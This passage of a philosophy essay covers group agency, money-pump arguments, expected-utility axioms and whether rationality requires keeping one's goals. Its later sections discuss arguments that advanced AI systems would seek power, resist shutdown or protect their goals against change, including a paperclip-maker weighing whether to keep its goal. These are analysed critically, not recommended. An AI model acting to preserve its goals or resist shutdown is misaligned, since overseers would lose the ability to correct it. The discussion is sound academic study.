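3. If it accepts all of them, it is committed to there being both a contract and a breach, and also to there not being both.
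4. If it accepts none of them, it has to accept the negation of the third, which is that there was both a contract and a breach. It then has to accept that there was a contract, which it has just refused to do.

The proof never mentions majorities, so raising or lowering the number of votes needed would not help.

### What the ways out cost

A group can avoid incoherence by giving up one of the conditions, usually systematicity. The members vote on some questions first, then use the results as premises to decide the rest. If the hall committee votes first on reopening and on whether it needs a loan, it will borrow.

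But the result depends on which questions come first. If the members first vote on whether they need a loan and whether to take one, they will decide that they need it but won't take it, so they will have to give up on reopening. If they first vote on whether to reopen and whether to borrow, they will decide to reopen without borrowing, and will have to conclude that they don't need a loan. This last procedure looks worst, because it uses two votes about what to do to settle a factual question about money. It resembles the person who drops a belief merely because she lacks the intention that would go with it. Ruling it out still leaves the other two procedures, and List and Pettit acknowledge that people often disagree about which questions should come first.

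Deciding the premises first can also commit a group to something that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and are considering whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition gets two votes, so if they decide the premises first, they will give up the pay rise. The same could happen at the village hall if reopening required a loan and the loan required a mortgage. If Maud opposed reopening, Owen denied that it required a loan and Priya denied that the loan required a mortgage, the committee would mortgage the building against the wishes of all three.

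The procedure also gives members a reason to vote insincerely. Maud could pretend to agree with Owen that donations will be enough, expecting the appeal to fail and the hall to stay shut. The committee would then be coherent, but only Owen would share its belief about the money.

Many groups vote on connected questions months apart. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If the earlier votes settle that decision, the outcome depends on the order of the questions, which gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the party revises an earlier vote, it overrules a majority whose members may not have changed their minds. If that vote set a goal, the party also fails to retain the goal. And if members can reopen any decision at any time, nobody can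 safely rely on one, for example by hiring a builder.

Giving up anonymity is simpler. The committee could let Priya's judgments count as its own, and it would then be exactly as coherent as she is. List and Pettit think that many corporations do something like this by giving their directors authority to keep the company's decisions consistent, though shareholders can revolt. The drawback is that members no longer have an equal say.

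The members might also talk until their opinions are less scattered, though not necessarily until they agree. This amounts to giving up universal domain. Majority voting works for an odd number of people if they can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, so the group is as consistent as that person. Priya, Owen and Maud can't form such a line, and more discussion might not change that.

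Finally, the committee could leave some questions undecided. With three questions, List and Pettit's result guarantees consistency if a decision requires more than two-thirds of the votes, which in a committee of three means all of them. No answer in the table has three votes, so the committee would decide nothing. It would be coherent, since without an end it could not reject the means to that end, but it would leave the leaking roof unrepaired.

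### A bylaw that makes an agent

List and Pettit, in *Group agency*, argue that group agents exist over and above the people who compose them. Pauer-Studer, in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, explains that they define an agent functionally, by what its states do. An agent needs states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them. Even a simple robot can qualify. A group can too, without having a mysterious life of its own, because its attitudes depend entirely on what its members contribute. But the group's attitude on a question isn't determined by its members' attitudes on that same question, since a group that decides the premises first may reject a conclusion that most members accept.

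Coherence matters on this account because the group's attitudes have to guide what it does. List and Pettit say it is hard to see how a group's contradictory judgments "could serve to guide action". When the builder telephones the next morning, the hall committee's secretary will find that the committee has decided to reopen the hall but refused to raise the money she believes this needs. To answer him, she will have to choose for herself which resolution to follow.

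The three members' majority decisions may not fit together. To guarantee that they do, the members have to add a rule, perhaps a bylaw that they could later repeal. Yet if List and Pettit are right, three people whose joint decisions never fitted together would not form an agent in addition to the three of them. On their view, the members can choose whether to adopt a rule that requires coherence, but it can still be a conceptual truth that any group agent is largely coherent. Whether these three people form such an agent is an empirical question.

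This helps explain some of the disagreement between the conceptual and empirical answers. An observer who counts incoherent votes is studying the individual votes from which a group agent might be formed, while a philosopher who says that agents must be coherent is stating a condition the group has to meet to be one. This doesn't settle how much coherence is enough. If the committee has set fees, paid a caretaker and kept accounts for ten years, one evening of inconsistent votes hardly shows that it was never an agent. But if it passes conflicting resolutions every month and acts on none of them, we lose nothing by talking only about Priya, Owen and Maud and not about a group agent.

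The bad evening is still a problem for Finlay's claim that nobody can intend an end and knowingly refuse the means. He could say that the committee doesn't intend to reopen the hall, because nothing it does is directed at reopening it. That is harder to say of a committee than of a man, since a committee may form an intention just by passing a resolution. But if nobody acts on the resolution, it looks more like the man's announcement that he intends to live than like an intention.

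### Who chooses the procedure?

Pauer-Studer thinks the functional account leaves out what matters most about group agents, which is that a group must choose its decision procedure for a reason. The account treats the procedure as a mechanical device, to be judged mainly by whether it works. A robot's program makes it the robot it is, but a court that decides to vote on premises does so because it thinks this is the right way to reach a verdict. She argues that an agent must therefore already exist to assess the procedure, so the procedure can't create the agent. The philosopher Leo Townsend raises a related question when he asks who makes corporate persons, which Pettit says are "made, not born".

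List and Pettit do discuss reasoning and critical reflection, and later in the book they require group persons to be able to recognise their obligations. Pauer-Studer objects that they add these abilities to the functional account without explaining how the two are connected.

Pauer-Studer's alternative draws on Korsgaard, who holds that certain standards make agency possible, and on Velleman, who holds that action aims at being intelligible to the agent. She does not follow Korsgaard in deriving morality from agency. She accepts Velleman's standard of intelligibility but thinks that what makes sense for an agent to do depends on its *normative identity*, meaning the values, norms and projects it endorses. A group's identity comes from its constitution, which sets out its legal form, structure and aims. A company that claims to respect workers' rights but moves production abroad to exploit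 weaker protections does not make sense by its own standards.

This gives the hall committee some guidance that a demand for coherence alone does not. If its constitution says the committee exists to keep the hall open, the members have a reason to borrow rather than abandon the plan. If the constitution also forbids debt, they have a reason to look harder at donations, but not to believe that donations will come when they won't.

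One might object that the functional account already includes a norm, because an agent that acts on its beliefs and desires has to take the means to its ends. Pauer-Studer replies that this norm is necessary but not sufficient. Someone could satisfy it by taking the means or dropping the end without asking whether there was a reason to do either. She doubts that such a person would be an agent "in the full sense".

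A functionalist can accept the doubt but say it concerns something more than agency. The rats at the lever seem to act on beliefs and desires without asking whether food is worth pursuing. On this view, Pauer-Studer has described what it takes to be a *person*, or an agent we can hold responsible. That would also give List and Pettit a reason to introduce obligations only later.

The founders can choose the procedure. Priya, Owen and Maud were agents before the committee existed, so they could agree on its bylaws without it. Once the committee exists, it can use those bylaws to amend them. Pauer-Studer also says that group agents come into existence when people found them, and someone has to write the constitution her account relies on. So explaining who chooses the procedure seems no harder for the functional account than for hers.

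The functionalist has more trouble explaining what it is for a group to respond to reasons. A bylaw could require the secretary to flag conflicting resolutions and the members to discuss which to change. This gives reflection a functional role, and Pauer-Studer offers little argument that every such description must be inadequate. But two committees might follow the same bylaw, one by weighing the reasons for each resolution and the other by always dropping the shortest. To explain why only the first is responding to reasons, the functionalist has to say more about what the discussion is sensitive to, and may need to mention good reasons to do so.

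Agents are subject to Pauer-Studer's standard but can fail to meet it. She cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which in 1989 divided into two branches that competed fiercely until they separated in 2000. She thinks this made no sense for a firm that was trying to succeed. But it was still a firm throughout, and presumably still an agent. Her account explains what was wrong with the firm better than it explains how little sense a group can make before it stops being an agent.

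She also hopes that intelligibility will push groups towards ethical conduct, because they have to justify themselves to the public. That may work for a company that has published a code of ethics, although the company could just as well restore its coherence by withdrawing the code. It works less well for cartels, which she includes among her examples of group agents, because a cartel that follows its constitution more faithfully will fix prices more effectively.

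## A trader who can be made to lose money: the constraints on an ideal agent

An incoherent committee may leave a roof unrepaired, but an incoherent trader can lose money. Suppose a trader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap anything for something she prefers. She starts with A, and a dealer makes her three offers:

1. C in exchange for A and a dollar. She prefers C to A, so she accepts.
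2. B in exchange for C and a dollar. She prefers B to C, so she accepts.
3. A in exchange for B and a dollar. She prefers A to B, so she accepts.

She has A again and is three dollars poorer. The dealer can repeat the trades, and if she began with $300, she will have no money left after a hundred rounds. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes an academic in 1955 who can have a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. He ignores small differences in salary but not large ones, much as Tversky's students did with odds. A dean who knows this charges him $20 for each change of contract.

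### What the dealer needs

The pump depends on several assumptions, including that the trader will pay for every swap she prefers. If she preferred C to A but would not pay even a cent to swap A for C, the dealer would get nothing. Gustafsson thinks that anyone who really prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, however small.

The dealer also has to keep making offers. If the dealer leaves after the first swap, the trader has paid a dollar for something she prefers. She is worse off by her own standards only after the second swap, when she has B, which she likes less than the A she started with.

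The third assumption is that she does not look ahead. Suppose she knows that the dealer will make these three offers and will leave as soon as she refuses one. If she got as far as the third offer, she would accept it and end up with A, three dollars poorer. So at the second offer she would refuse and keep C, having paid only one dollar. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between A and C less a dollar. She accepts that offer and refuses the next. This reasoning from the last choice to the first, called backward induction, blocks the pump.

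But looking ahead can also cost her money. In another of Gustafsson's pumps, the dealer leaves as soon as she *accepts* an offer, and the offers are different:

1. She keeps A and pays a dollar.
2. She swaps A for B, free of charge.
3. She swaps A for C, free of charge.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A for nothing. But she prefers C to A, so she would accept C at the third offer. Knowing this, she would accept B at the second, because she prefers B to C. At the first offer she therefore expects that refusing will leave her with B. She would rather have A, even at the cost of a dollar, so she pays to keep what she already has. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* explains that in a pump where every choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealing, the argument does not have to assume that she would still trust her own judgement after making an irrational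 choice.

She could escape even this pump by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to turn down C at the third offer while still preferring it, which is irrational. If her decision made her stop preferring C, she would have escaped only by giving up her circular preferences. This is a fair reply if the question is whether such preferences are rational, but it doesn't help us predict what a stubborn trader will do, since she may refuse the third offer even if doing so is irrational.

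The money pump does not support the idea that circular preferences are impossible, because the trader must have them to lose money because of them. Davidson could say that the story misdescribes her, but he would then need another explanation of what is wrong with circular preferences.

### Four axioms

Transitivity is one of four axioms in the standard version of expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if her preferences satisfy all four:

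- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B, when the two gambles are otherwise the same.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she would give up B for a gamble between A and C if A were likely enough, and would keep B if C were likely enough.

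Transitivity here covers indifference as well as preference, so people can violate it without choosing in a circle. Gustafsson imagines someone who cares only about how her coffee tastes. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent within each pair. But she can tell three from one, and prefers three. Her preferences seem possible, even ordinary. The pumps above don't work on her, because she has no reason to pay for a cup that tastes the same. Gustafsson has another pump for people like her, but it assumes that their preferences are complete.

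Someone who violates independence need not be strange either. A cautious person might prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. She might also prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, because the odds are similar and the prize is bigger. But a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 is the same as a 25 per cent chance of getting the 80 per cent gamble, so if she prefers the certain $3,000 to that gamble, independence requires her to prefer the 25 per cent chance of $3,000 as well.

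Gustafsson's pump for independence works on her. Suppose she has a ticket with a one-in-four chance of winning the 80 per cent gamble. The dealer says he will offer her $3,000 for the gamble if she wins it. She knows she would accept, so her ticket is now effectively a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, which she likes less than the original ticket. She therefore pays the dealer a dollar not to make the offer, though she could have kept the original ticket for nothing by refusing the $3,000.

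Gustafsson's example of someone who violates continuity is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. Few people live like this, since anyone who crosses a road to buy candy takes some risk. But nobody has found a money pump that guarantees such a person a loss. Gustafsson offers what he calls "almost" a money-pump argument, in which she will pay the same fixed amount to remove a 10 per cent risk of death, a 1 per cent risk, a 0.1 per cent risk and so on without limit.

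### An egg and a wedding album

Completeness is the most disputed of the four axioms. A trader who has to take one of two things can still violate it, because she can take one without having ranked them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, describes a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, as she might be between two pots of ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to either would make her prefer it. But she might still have no preference after a dollar was added to the egg, in which case she would have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

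A test like this can suggest a gap in an agent's preferences where there is none. The coffee drinker is indifferent between a cup with one lump of sugar and a cup with two. She is still indifferent between them after we improve the first cup by adding two lumps, yet she can easily compare the cups. The test therefore reveals a gap only if the agent meets certain conditions of rationality. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens 2025) works out exactly what those conditions are.

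A trader with a gap in her preferences could lose money. Suppose she has the egg, and the dealer offers her the album for it, then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, so she might accept both. She might equally refuse the second, and Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than something she has already turned down, which would ensure that she refused. She turned down the egg when she took the album, and she would rather have the egg than the egg and a dollar less, so she keeps the album.

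Thornley argues that this policy never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she can work out what she would do later. Suppose she passes up A and then has to choose between B and C. If the policy rules out B, she must prefer A to B. The policy would conflict with her preferences only if she also preferred B to C. But then she would prefer A to C as well, so she would have foreseen that both later options were worse and would not have passed up A.

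Gustafsson denies that rationality requires anything like this policy. Once the egg has gone, he argues, it is a sunk cost, and the fact that she could have kept it should not affect what she does next. He thinks a rational trader would avoid the loss earlier, by refusing the first swap as a precaution. It might end badly, and it could not end with anything she prefers to the egg. But such caution makes her vulnerable to a longer pump. The dealer makes four offers and leaves as soon as she accepts one:

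1. She keeps the egg and pays one dollar.
2. She keeps the egg and pays two dollars.
3. She swaps the egg for the album.
4. She swaps the egg for the album and pays one dollar.

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, since she has no preference. So she should accept the third, because refusing might leave her with the album less a dollar and could not lead to anything she prefers to the album. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between the album and the egg less two dollars, and could choose either. So she should accept the first, because refusing might cost her two dollars. She ends up paying a dollar to keep an egg that she could have kept by refusing all four offers.

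This seems too cautious. Saying no four times would not go against any of her preferences, so she has little reason to pay. Gustafsson grants that his argument fails if rationality requires people to stick to a plan when they have no preference for departing from it, but he denies that rationality requires this. Still, the trader can avoid paying by sticking to her plan, whether or not rationality requires her to.

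According to *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to popularise the claim that incoherence always leaves an agent worse off, was not satisfied and asked Thornley to describe something an agent actually does that is "incoherent yet not dominated". (A choice is dominated if another available choice is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.) The trader seems to be an example. She refuses to swap the egg for the album and a dollar if she starts with the egg, and refuses to swap the album for the egg and a dollar if she starts with the album. No ranking of eggs, albums and dollars explains both refusals, but she loses nothing by them.

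John Wentworth once used a similar example, about an agent that will not trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. But in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that such an agent could do better, even by its original preferences, if it committed itself to a more complete set. Suppose a worker cares about pay and holidays but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She is offered $300 for a day's holiday, and later three days' holiday for $100. If she refuses both because she can't compare them with what she has, she misses a net gain of $200 and two days' holiday.

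She can see that accepting both offers is better even if she can't compare every amount of pay with every amount of holiday. But if a coin toss decides which of the two offers she gets, she will do better on average in both pay and holiday only if she is ready to accept either offer. For these offers, she would then act as if she had a rate of exchange between pay and holiday. So an agent with gaps in its preferences is under some pressure to fill them, at least where it faces many uncertain trades. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes the general claim, with theorems meant to show that gaps need not lead an agent to choose dominated strategies.

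### Are there any coherence theorems?

Completeness matters in debates about AI because of an argument that Thornley reconstructs as follows:

1. There are theorems which state that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent such agents as maximising expected utility.

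Those who use the argument often add that such agents are likely to seek power and resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the first premise is false. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the four axioms with expected utility, but it is not about losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but these arguments do not constrain preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments do argue from avoiding losses to the axioms, but they are not theorems, because they depend on debatable assumptions about how the trader will choose. *Let's look for coherence theorems* makes the claim precise and proves that it is false in general.

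The AI researcher Rohin Shah answered Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch between states of the world, and never loses money overall on a series of switches that returns it to its starting state. If it would pay to move from one state to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Otherwise it would lose money over the three switches.

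Thornley accepts the proof but points out that it rules out only circular preferences. An agent with a price for every switch has no gaps in its preferences, so Shah has assumed completeness from the start. Shah agrees that there are no coherence theorems as Thornley defines them, but thinks the definition is odd, because anyone who puts a theorem into ordinary English leaves out some of its assumptions. That is a reasonable defence of the people who wrote about these theorems, but the argument about AI still needs some reason to expect that advanced agents will have complete preferences.

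### Would a capable machine avoid the pump?

Even if there were a money pump for every axiom, a machine might not be immune to them all. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) considers AI systems with roughly human abilities or better. Bales thinks that developers' hard work to make such systems competent won't remove every preference that could lose the systems money, because the benefits of full immunity are too small and the drawbacks too large.

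The benefits of coherent preferences are small because a money pump does no harm unless someone operates it. The dealer has to know the machine's preferences and have access to whatever it wants to trade, which might be a rare mineral. Gustafsson treats the chance of meeting such a dealer as irrelevant because he thinks rationality should not depend on luck. But that chance matters a great deal for predicting what machines will be like. A dealer can also lie, threaten, or know more about the stock market, and coherent preferences don't protect against any of these.

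On the other side, developers who spend effort on making preferences coherent can't spend it on, say, teaching the machine about finance. Calculating expected utility exactly is also beyond any computer if the descriptions of the world are detailed enough. Bales points out that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can make their preferences circular, and yet boards that vote in this way run successful businesses. He expects only that the threat of exploitation will push advanced systems towards maximising expected utility, mostly in the situations they are likely to meet. (On completeness he is less sceptical than Thornley, and suspects that as a prediction about behaviour the pump works.)

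Bales adds that we can describe any machine as acting as if it were maximising expected utility, whatever it does, so learning only this about a machine would tell us nothing. A machine might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. We can still fit this to the description by saying that it values a banana most at the first swap, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third. To predict anything, we have to limit what the machine can want, for example by assuming that it doesn't care when it has which fruit, and we need to know something about the machine to do that.

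### Omohundro's self-repairing systems

Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that self-improving systems would remove such weaknesses themselves. He thought that a system that does not maximise expected utility has "vulnerabilities" that make it "lose resources without benefit". As Bales summarises the rest of the argument, an AI system can modify itself more easily than a person can, because it consists of code, and it has an incentive to do so if its preferences are exploitable. For the system to repair itself, at least the following must be true:

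- its incoherence is likely to cost it resources that it wants;
- it can find the incoherence;
- it can change its preferences without too much expense or risk;
- by its present preferences, the repaired system would do better than the original;
- it takes the means to its ends, so it goes ahead.

Thornley thinks the argument goes wrong before the step about self-repair, because Omohundro ignores completeness and so assumes that an agent whose preferences don't go in circles must rank all its options.

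The fourth condition is open to doubt. Bales imagines a system that is designing its successor and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To break the circle, it could make the successor prefer A to C. But the successor would then pay to exchange C for A, which the original system considers worse. Breaking the circle elsewhere would cause the same kind of problem. The system might therefore prefer to keep the circular preferences, much as it might resist a change that removed one of its goals.

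The fifth condition is means-end coherence itself. A system that did not take the means to its ends would not repair its preferences either, however much money it was losing. So self-repair could extend coherence to other parts of a system only if some part already had it.

Omohundro predicts that self-improving systems will make their preferences coherent, because incoherence wastes resources. This may be true of most such systems, but it can't be a conceptual truth that agents have coherent preferences if some agents have to repair theirs, since they are already agents before the repair.

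### Three readings of one assumption

Social scientists also build models of idealised traders, and they disagree about what the models assume. Tiefensee (2015), in *Why the Realist-Instrumentalist Debate about Rational Choice Rests on a Mistake*, compares three readings of the assumption that a rational agent chooses the best means to her ends, given her beliefs. Suppose a model predicts that the trader will stop dealing before she has lost much money. Realists read the model as an empirical description, at least roughly true, of how traders make decisions. Instrumentalists read it as treating traders *as if* they were rational, and they judge it only by whether its predictions are correct. For them, a trader who stops because she is bored confirms the model as well as one who stops because she has noticed that her trades go in a circle.

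Tiefensee herself reads the assumption of rationality as normative. To call a choice rational is to approve of it, and we expect people to act on such judgements. If John intends to go to Berlin and agrees that the rational thing is to take the train, we expect him to take it. She concludes that observations of traders can neither confirm nor refute the assumption. She also accepts Davidson's view that agents must be at least minimally rational. The trader who loses three dollars is irrational only locally, because if nothing she did made sense, she would have no preferences for a dealer to exploit.

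This leaves realists and instrumentalists with more to argue about than Tiefensee suggests. Even if every agent is minimally rational, we don't know whether most traders would stop after losing one dollar, after losing three, or not at all. An economist who wants to predict prices needs to know this. Tiefensee accepts that whether people pursue their material self-interest is an open question, because it depends on what they want. But how well their preferences fit together, beyond the minimum every agent meets, seems just as open.

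### One decision at a time

The money pump combines choices that the trader makes one after another. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, doubts that rationality requires all of a person's preferences to fit together across different decisions. He discusses an experiment in which students chose between a job paying $31,500 with 15 days' holiday and one paying $36,500 with 5 days. Most chose the second. But when the researchers asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday as good as the first job, most named a figure above $36,500, which implied that they preferred the first. Other experiments have found similar reversals in many settings, including real betting. They suggest that people often construct their preferences when they need them, and that the preferences they construct depend on the question.

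Kim concludes that the basic demand for coherence applies within a particular decision problem and is relative to a person's goals. Someone might prefer seafood to steak when planning a holiday and steak to seafood when choosing lunch. To be coherent across all possible decisions, he would need a view about everything that could ever be at stake and every way the world might be. Nobody can grasp such possibilities in full detail. Kim compares demanding coherence across all possible decisions to asking people for a transitive ranking of dog alarms that are too high-pitched for humans to hear.

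Gustafsson answers part of this by comparing a person to a calculator. A calculator does not store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it has a procedure for adding any two. A person could likewise have complete preferences by having a procedure for ranking options as they come up. But in the job experiment, the procedure gave different answers to what should have been the same question. A calculator that did this would not have a complete and consistent set of sums, whether stored or computed.

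Kim's view still lets us criticise the trader, because all three of her swaps affect one thing she wants, her money. If she made them over thirty years, each for a different purpose, it would be much less clear that anything had gone wrong. Kim also recognises a more global side to rationality, but he treats it as a matter of degree.

### From the ideal trader to a real one

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is true of every agent that satisfies the axioms, and we can know this without observing any agents. In the same way, we know that the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees. But a surveyor who wants to apply this to a field has to find out whether the field is flat and has three straight sides, which she can't learn from geometry. Likewise, we can't learn from the theorem whether a particular trader satisfies the axioms.

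A triangular field with nearly straight sides has angles that add up to nearly 180 degrees. Whether a nearly coherent trader behaves nearly like an ideal one depends on what we want to predict. If her only fault is the preference gap between the egg and the album, she will still certainly take ten dollars rather than nine. But an ideal trader who keeps the album when offered the egg would certainly give up the egg for the album and a dollar, while this trader might refuse both trades.

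The ideal trader is also an uncertain guide to what real traders should do. Someone who spends an afternoon making her preferences consistent just to avoid losing three dollars may have wasted her time.

The coffee drinker, the cautious gambler and the owner of the egg all have intentions, and each violates an axiom. To expect a real agent to satisfy the axioms, we need evidence about how it acquired its preferences and what it has lost through its mistakes. Whether an AI satisfies them depends partly on what developers choose to build. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proposes training artificial agents to have gaps in their preferences so that they will be useful without resisting shutdown, but only experiments can show whether such training works.

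## A button that removes a goal: whether rationality requires keeping one's goals

A money pump tests whether an agent's preferences fit together. An agent could pass every such test today and have quite different goals tomorrow, so a requirement to keep one's goals needs a separate argument. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she has done half by Monday evening. She then learns that she will lose this goal overnight, and so never finish, unless she presses a button before midnight. She wants the wall to be blue for its own sake, and pressing the button has no downside for her. Would she be irrational not to press it?

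Her story simplifies an example from Southan, Ward and Semler's *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They think she could leave the button alone without failing to take the means to her ends. They are arguing against Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who think almost any intelligent agent would have a reason to press it.

### Why press the button?

Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system has a basic drive to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self pursues that goal too. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes much the same argument but avoids the word "drive", which suggests an urge that an agent might resist. He points out that most people have a reason to fill in their tax returns, whatever else they want, but don't normally have an urge to. Similarly, Marian has a reason to press the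 button because she wants the wall to be blue, and she would have the same reason if she wanted it to be green.

The argument applies only to terminal goals. Bostrom thinks a computer program that can copy itself might care more about keeping these goals than about surviving, because losing one copy does little harm if the others pursue the same goals. Similarly, Marian could leave the button alone if her brother also wanted a blue wall and was going to finish it on Tuesday.

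Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might have reason to change a terminal goal:

- Others can see its goals. An agent that nobody trusts might adopt the terminal goal of keeping its promises, so that others will make deals with it.
- Others care what its goals are. It might change a goal to please them, or to annoy them.
- It has a goal about its own goals. A selfish person may want to become someone who values compassion.
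- Storing the goal costs more than it is worth, because the goal will hardly ever affect a decision.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives an example of the second kind. A powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a weaker one that wants only paperclips, and orders it to want to preserve ecosystems too. The captive has to work out which response will lead to more paperclips, and it might be to obey.

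In all these cases the agent's present goals favour the change. Marian should likewise give up her goal if a reliable painter offered to finish the wall in blue on condition that she stopped caring about it. Bostrom adds that people often seem happy to let their goals drift, and sometimes change them knowingly. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

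So "a rational agent keeps its goals" can't mean that it keeps them whatever happens. Even with exceptions, it could express at least four different claims:

- Keeping a goal is a means to achieving it, so goal retention follows from means-end coherence.
- Keeping a goal is part of having one.
- Rationality includes a separate norm about how an agent's goals at one time should relate to its goals at another.
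- Many agents will in fact keep their goals.

Omohundro and Bostrom want to predict what intelligent machines will do, and they base the prediction on reasoning about means and ends.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler reject the reasoning about means and ends. Applied to Marian, their argument runs as follows:

1. Instrumental rationality requires her only to take the means to goals she has.
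2. On Monday she has the goal of painting the wall, and she does a day's painting.
3. On Tuesday she does no painting, but she no longer has the goal.
4. So she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has.

In another of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to abandon it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. Declining goes against her old goal but not against any goal she has now.

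They distinguish taking suitable means to one's ends (means-rationality) from choosing one's ends for reasons (ends-rationality). Marian might have good reasons to keep wanting a blue wall, perhaps because having a project makes her happier. A pacifist would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he believes killing is wrong. But Bostrom can't rely on reasons like these. He holds that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at predicting, planning and reasoning about means, could go with more or less any terminal goal. So his argument has to work for a machine that has no moral beliefs, no well-being and no reason for wanting what it wants.

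Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually rational and usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. Southan argues only that an agent that drops a goal is not being irrational about means.

It gets some support from the wide-scope reading of means-end coherence. On that reading, Marian can avoid incoherence by giving up on the wall instead of pressing the button. If that is a legitimate way to be coherent, means-end coherence can't require her to keep the goal. Even the narrow-scope reading, which requires her to press the button as long as she has the goal, doesn't require her to keep it.

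### Ten minutes to midnight

But on Monday evening Marian still has her goal, and she knows the wall will never be blue unless she presses the button. Pressing it therefore seems to be a necessary means to a goal she has. Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They agree that an agent is normally irrational if she ensures now that she will lack the means later, as Marian would be if she poured away Tuesday's paint. But they make an exception when what she will lack is the goal itself. They argue that the goal will fail only on Tuesday, when she will no longer have it.

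This answer confuses failing to take the means with failing to achieve the goal. Suppose Marian leaves the button alone, and on Tuesday a neighbour finishes the wall as a surprise. Her wall is blue, but on Monday she still refused what she thought was the only means. At ten minutes to midnight she intends to finish the wall, believes that she will finish it only if she intends now to press the button, and does not intend to press it. This is enough to make her means-end incoherent, regardless of when the goal would fail or whether anyone would still hold it by then.

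We can test Southan, Ward and Semler's exception on a case with no button. A dying man intends his house to go to his niece, and knows that it will go to her only if he signs a will tonight. He doesn't sign. His goal will fail only after his death, when he has no goals, yet he is as clearly incoherent as the man in the burning hotel. Southan, Ward and Semler could reply that their exception doesn't cover him, because the means he lacks is a signature and not a goal. But they justify the exception on the grounds that the goal will fail when it is no longer the agent's, and that is as true of him as it is of Marian.

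The objection works only if Marian keeps her goal until midnight. Suppose instead that at ten minutes to midnight she looks at the half-painted wall and decides she likes it as it is. She gives up her goal at that moment, and on the wide-scope reading she has done nothing wrong. She never had the goal after deciding to give it up, because deciding not to finish the wall is the same thing as ceasing to intend to finish it. Ronya seems to have changed her mind about cake in the same way. It would be different if Marian booked a hypnotist to remove the goal at midnight, because she would then spend the evening with a goal she had arranged to defeat.

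So means-end coherence allows an agent to drop a goal, but not to keep it while knowingly refusing to protect it. If Finlay is right, no agent can do the second, because if Marian knowingly leaves the button alone, she no longer intends to finish the wall. On his view, it is a conceptual truth that agents protect the goals they have in cases like this, but they can stop having a goal at any moment.

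Means-end coherence also concerns only *necessary* means. If Marian had an even chance of keeping her goal without the button, she could coherently choose not to press it. Omohundro and Bostrom need a theory on which she should press the button whenever that makes a blue wall more likely. Decision theory gives them one, since it compares options by their expected utility. But the agent has to choose which goal to use when calculating the utilities.

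### Paperclips and cakes

Suppose a machine wants to make paperclips and can change its goal. If it keeps its goal, it will make 10 paperclips today and 10 tomorrow. If it changes its goal, it will make 12 paperclips today, but tomorrow it will want cakes instead and make 15 cakes and no paperclips. Its choice depends on how it scores the two days.

| How the machine scores its options | Keep the goal | Change it | Choice |
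|---|---|---|---|
| By today's goal, over both days | 20 | 12 | Keep |
| By today's goal, today only | 10 | 12 | Change |
| By whichever goal it has each day | 20 | 27 | Change |

A machine that scores both days by today's goal may keep that goal even if it cares less about tomorrow than today. If it values a paperclip tomorrow at some fraction *d* of a paperclip today, keeping the goal is worth 10 + 10*d*, which is more than 12 whenever *d* is more than one-fifth. It would have to be very short-sighted to change its goal for two extra paperclips.

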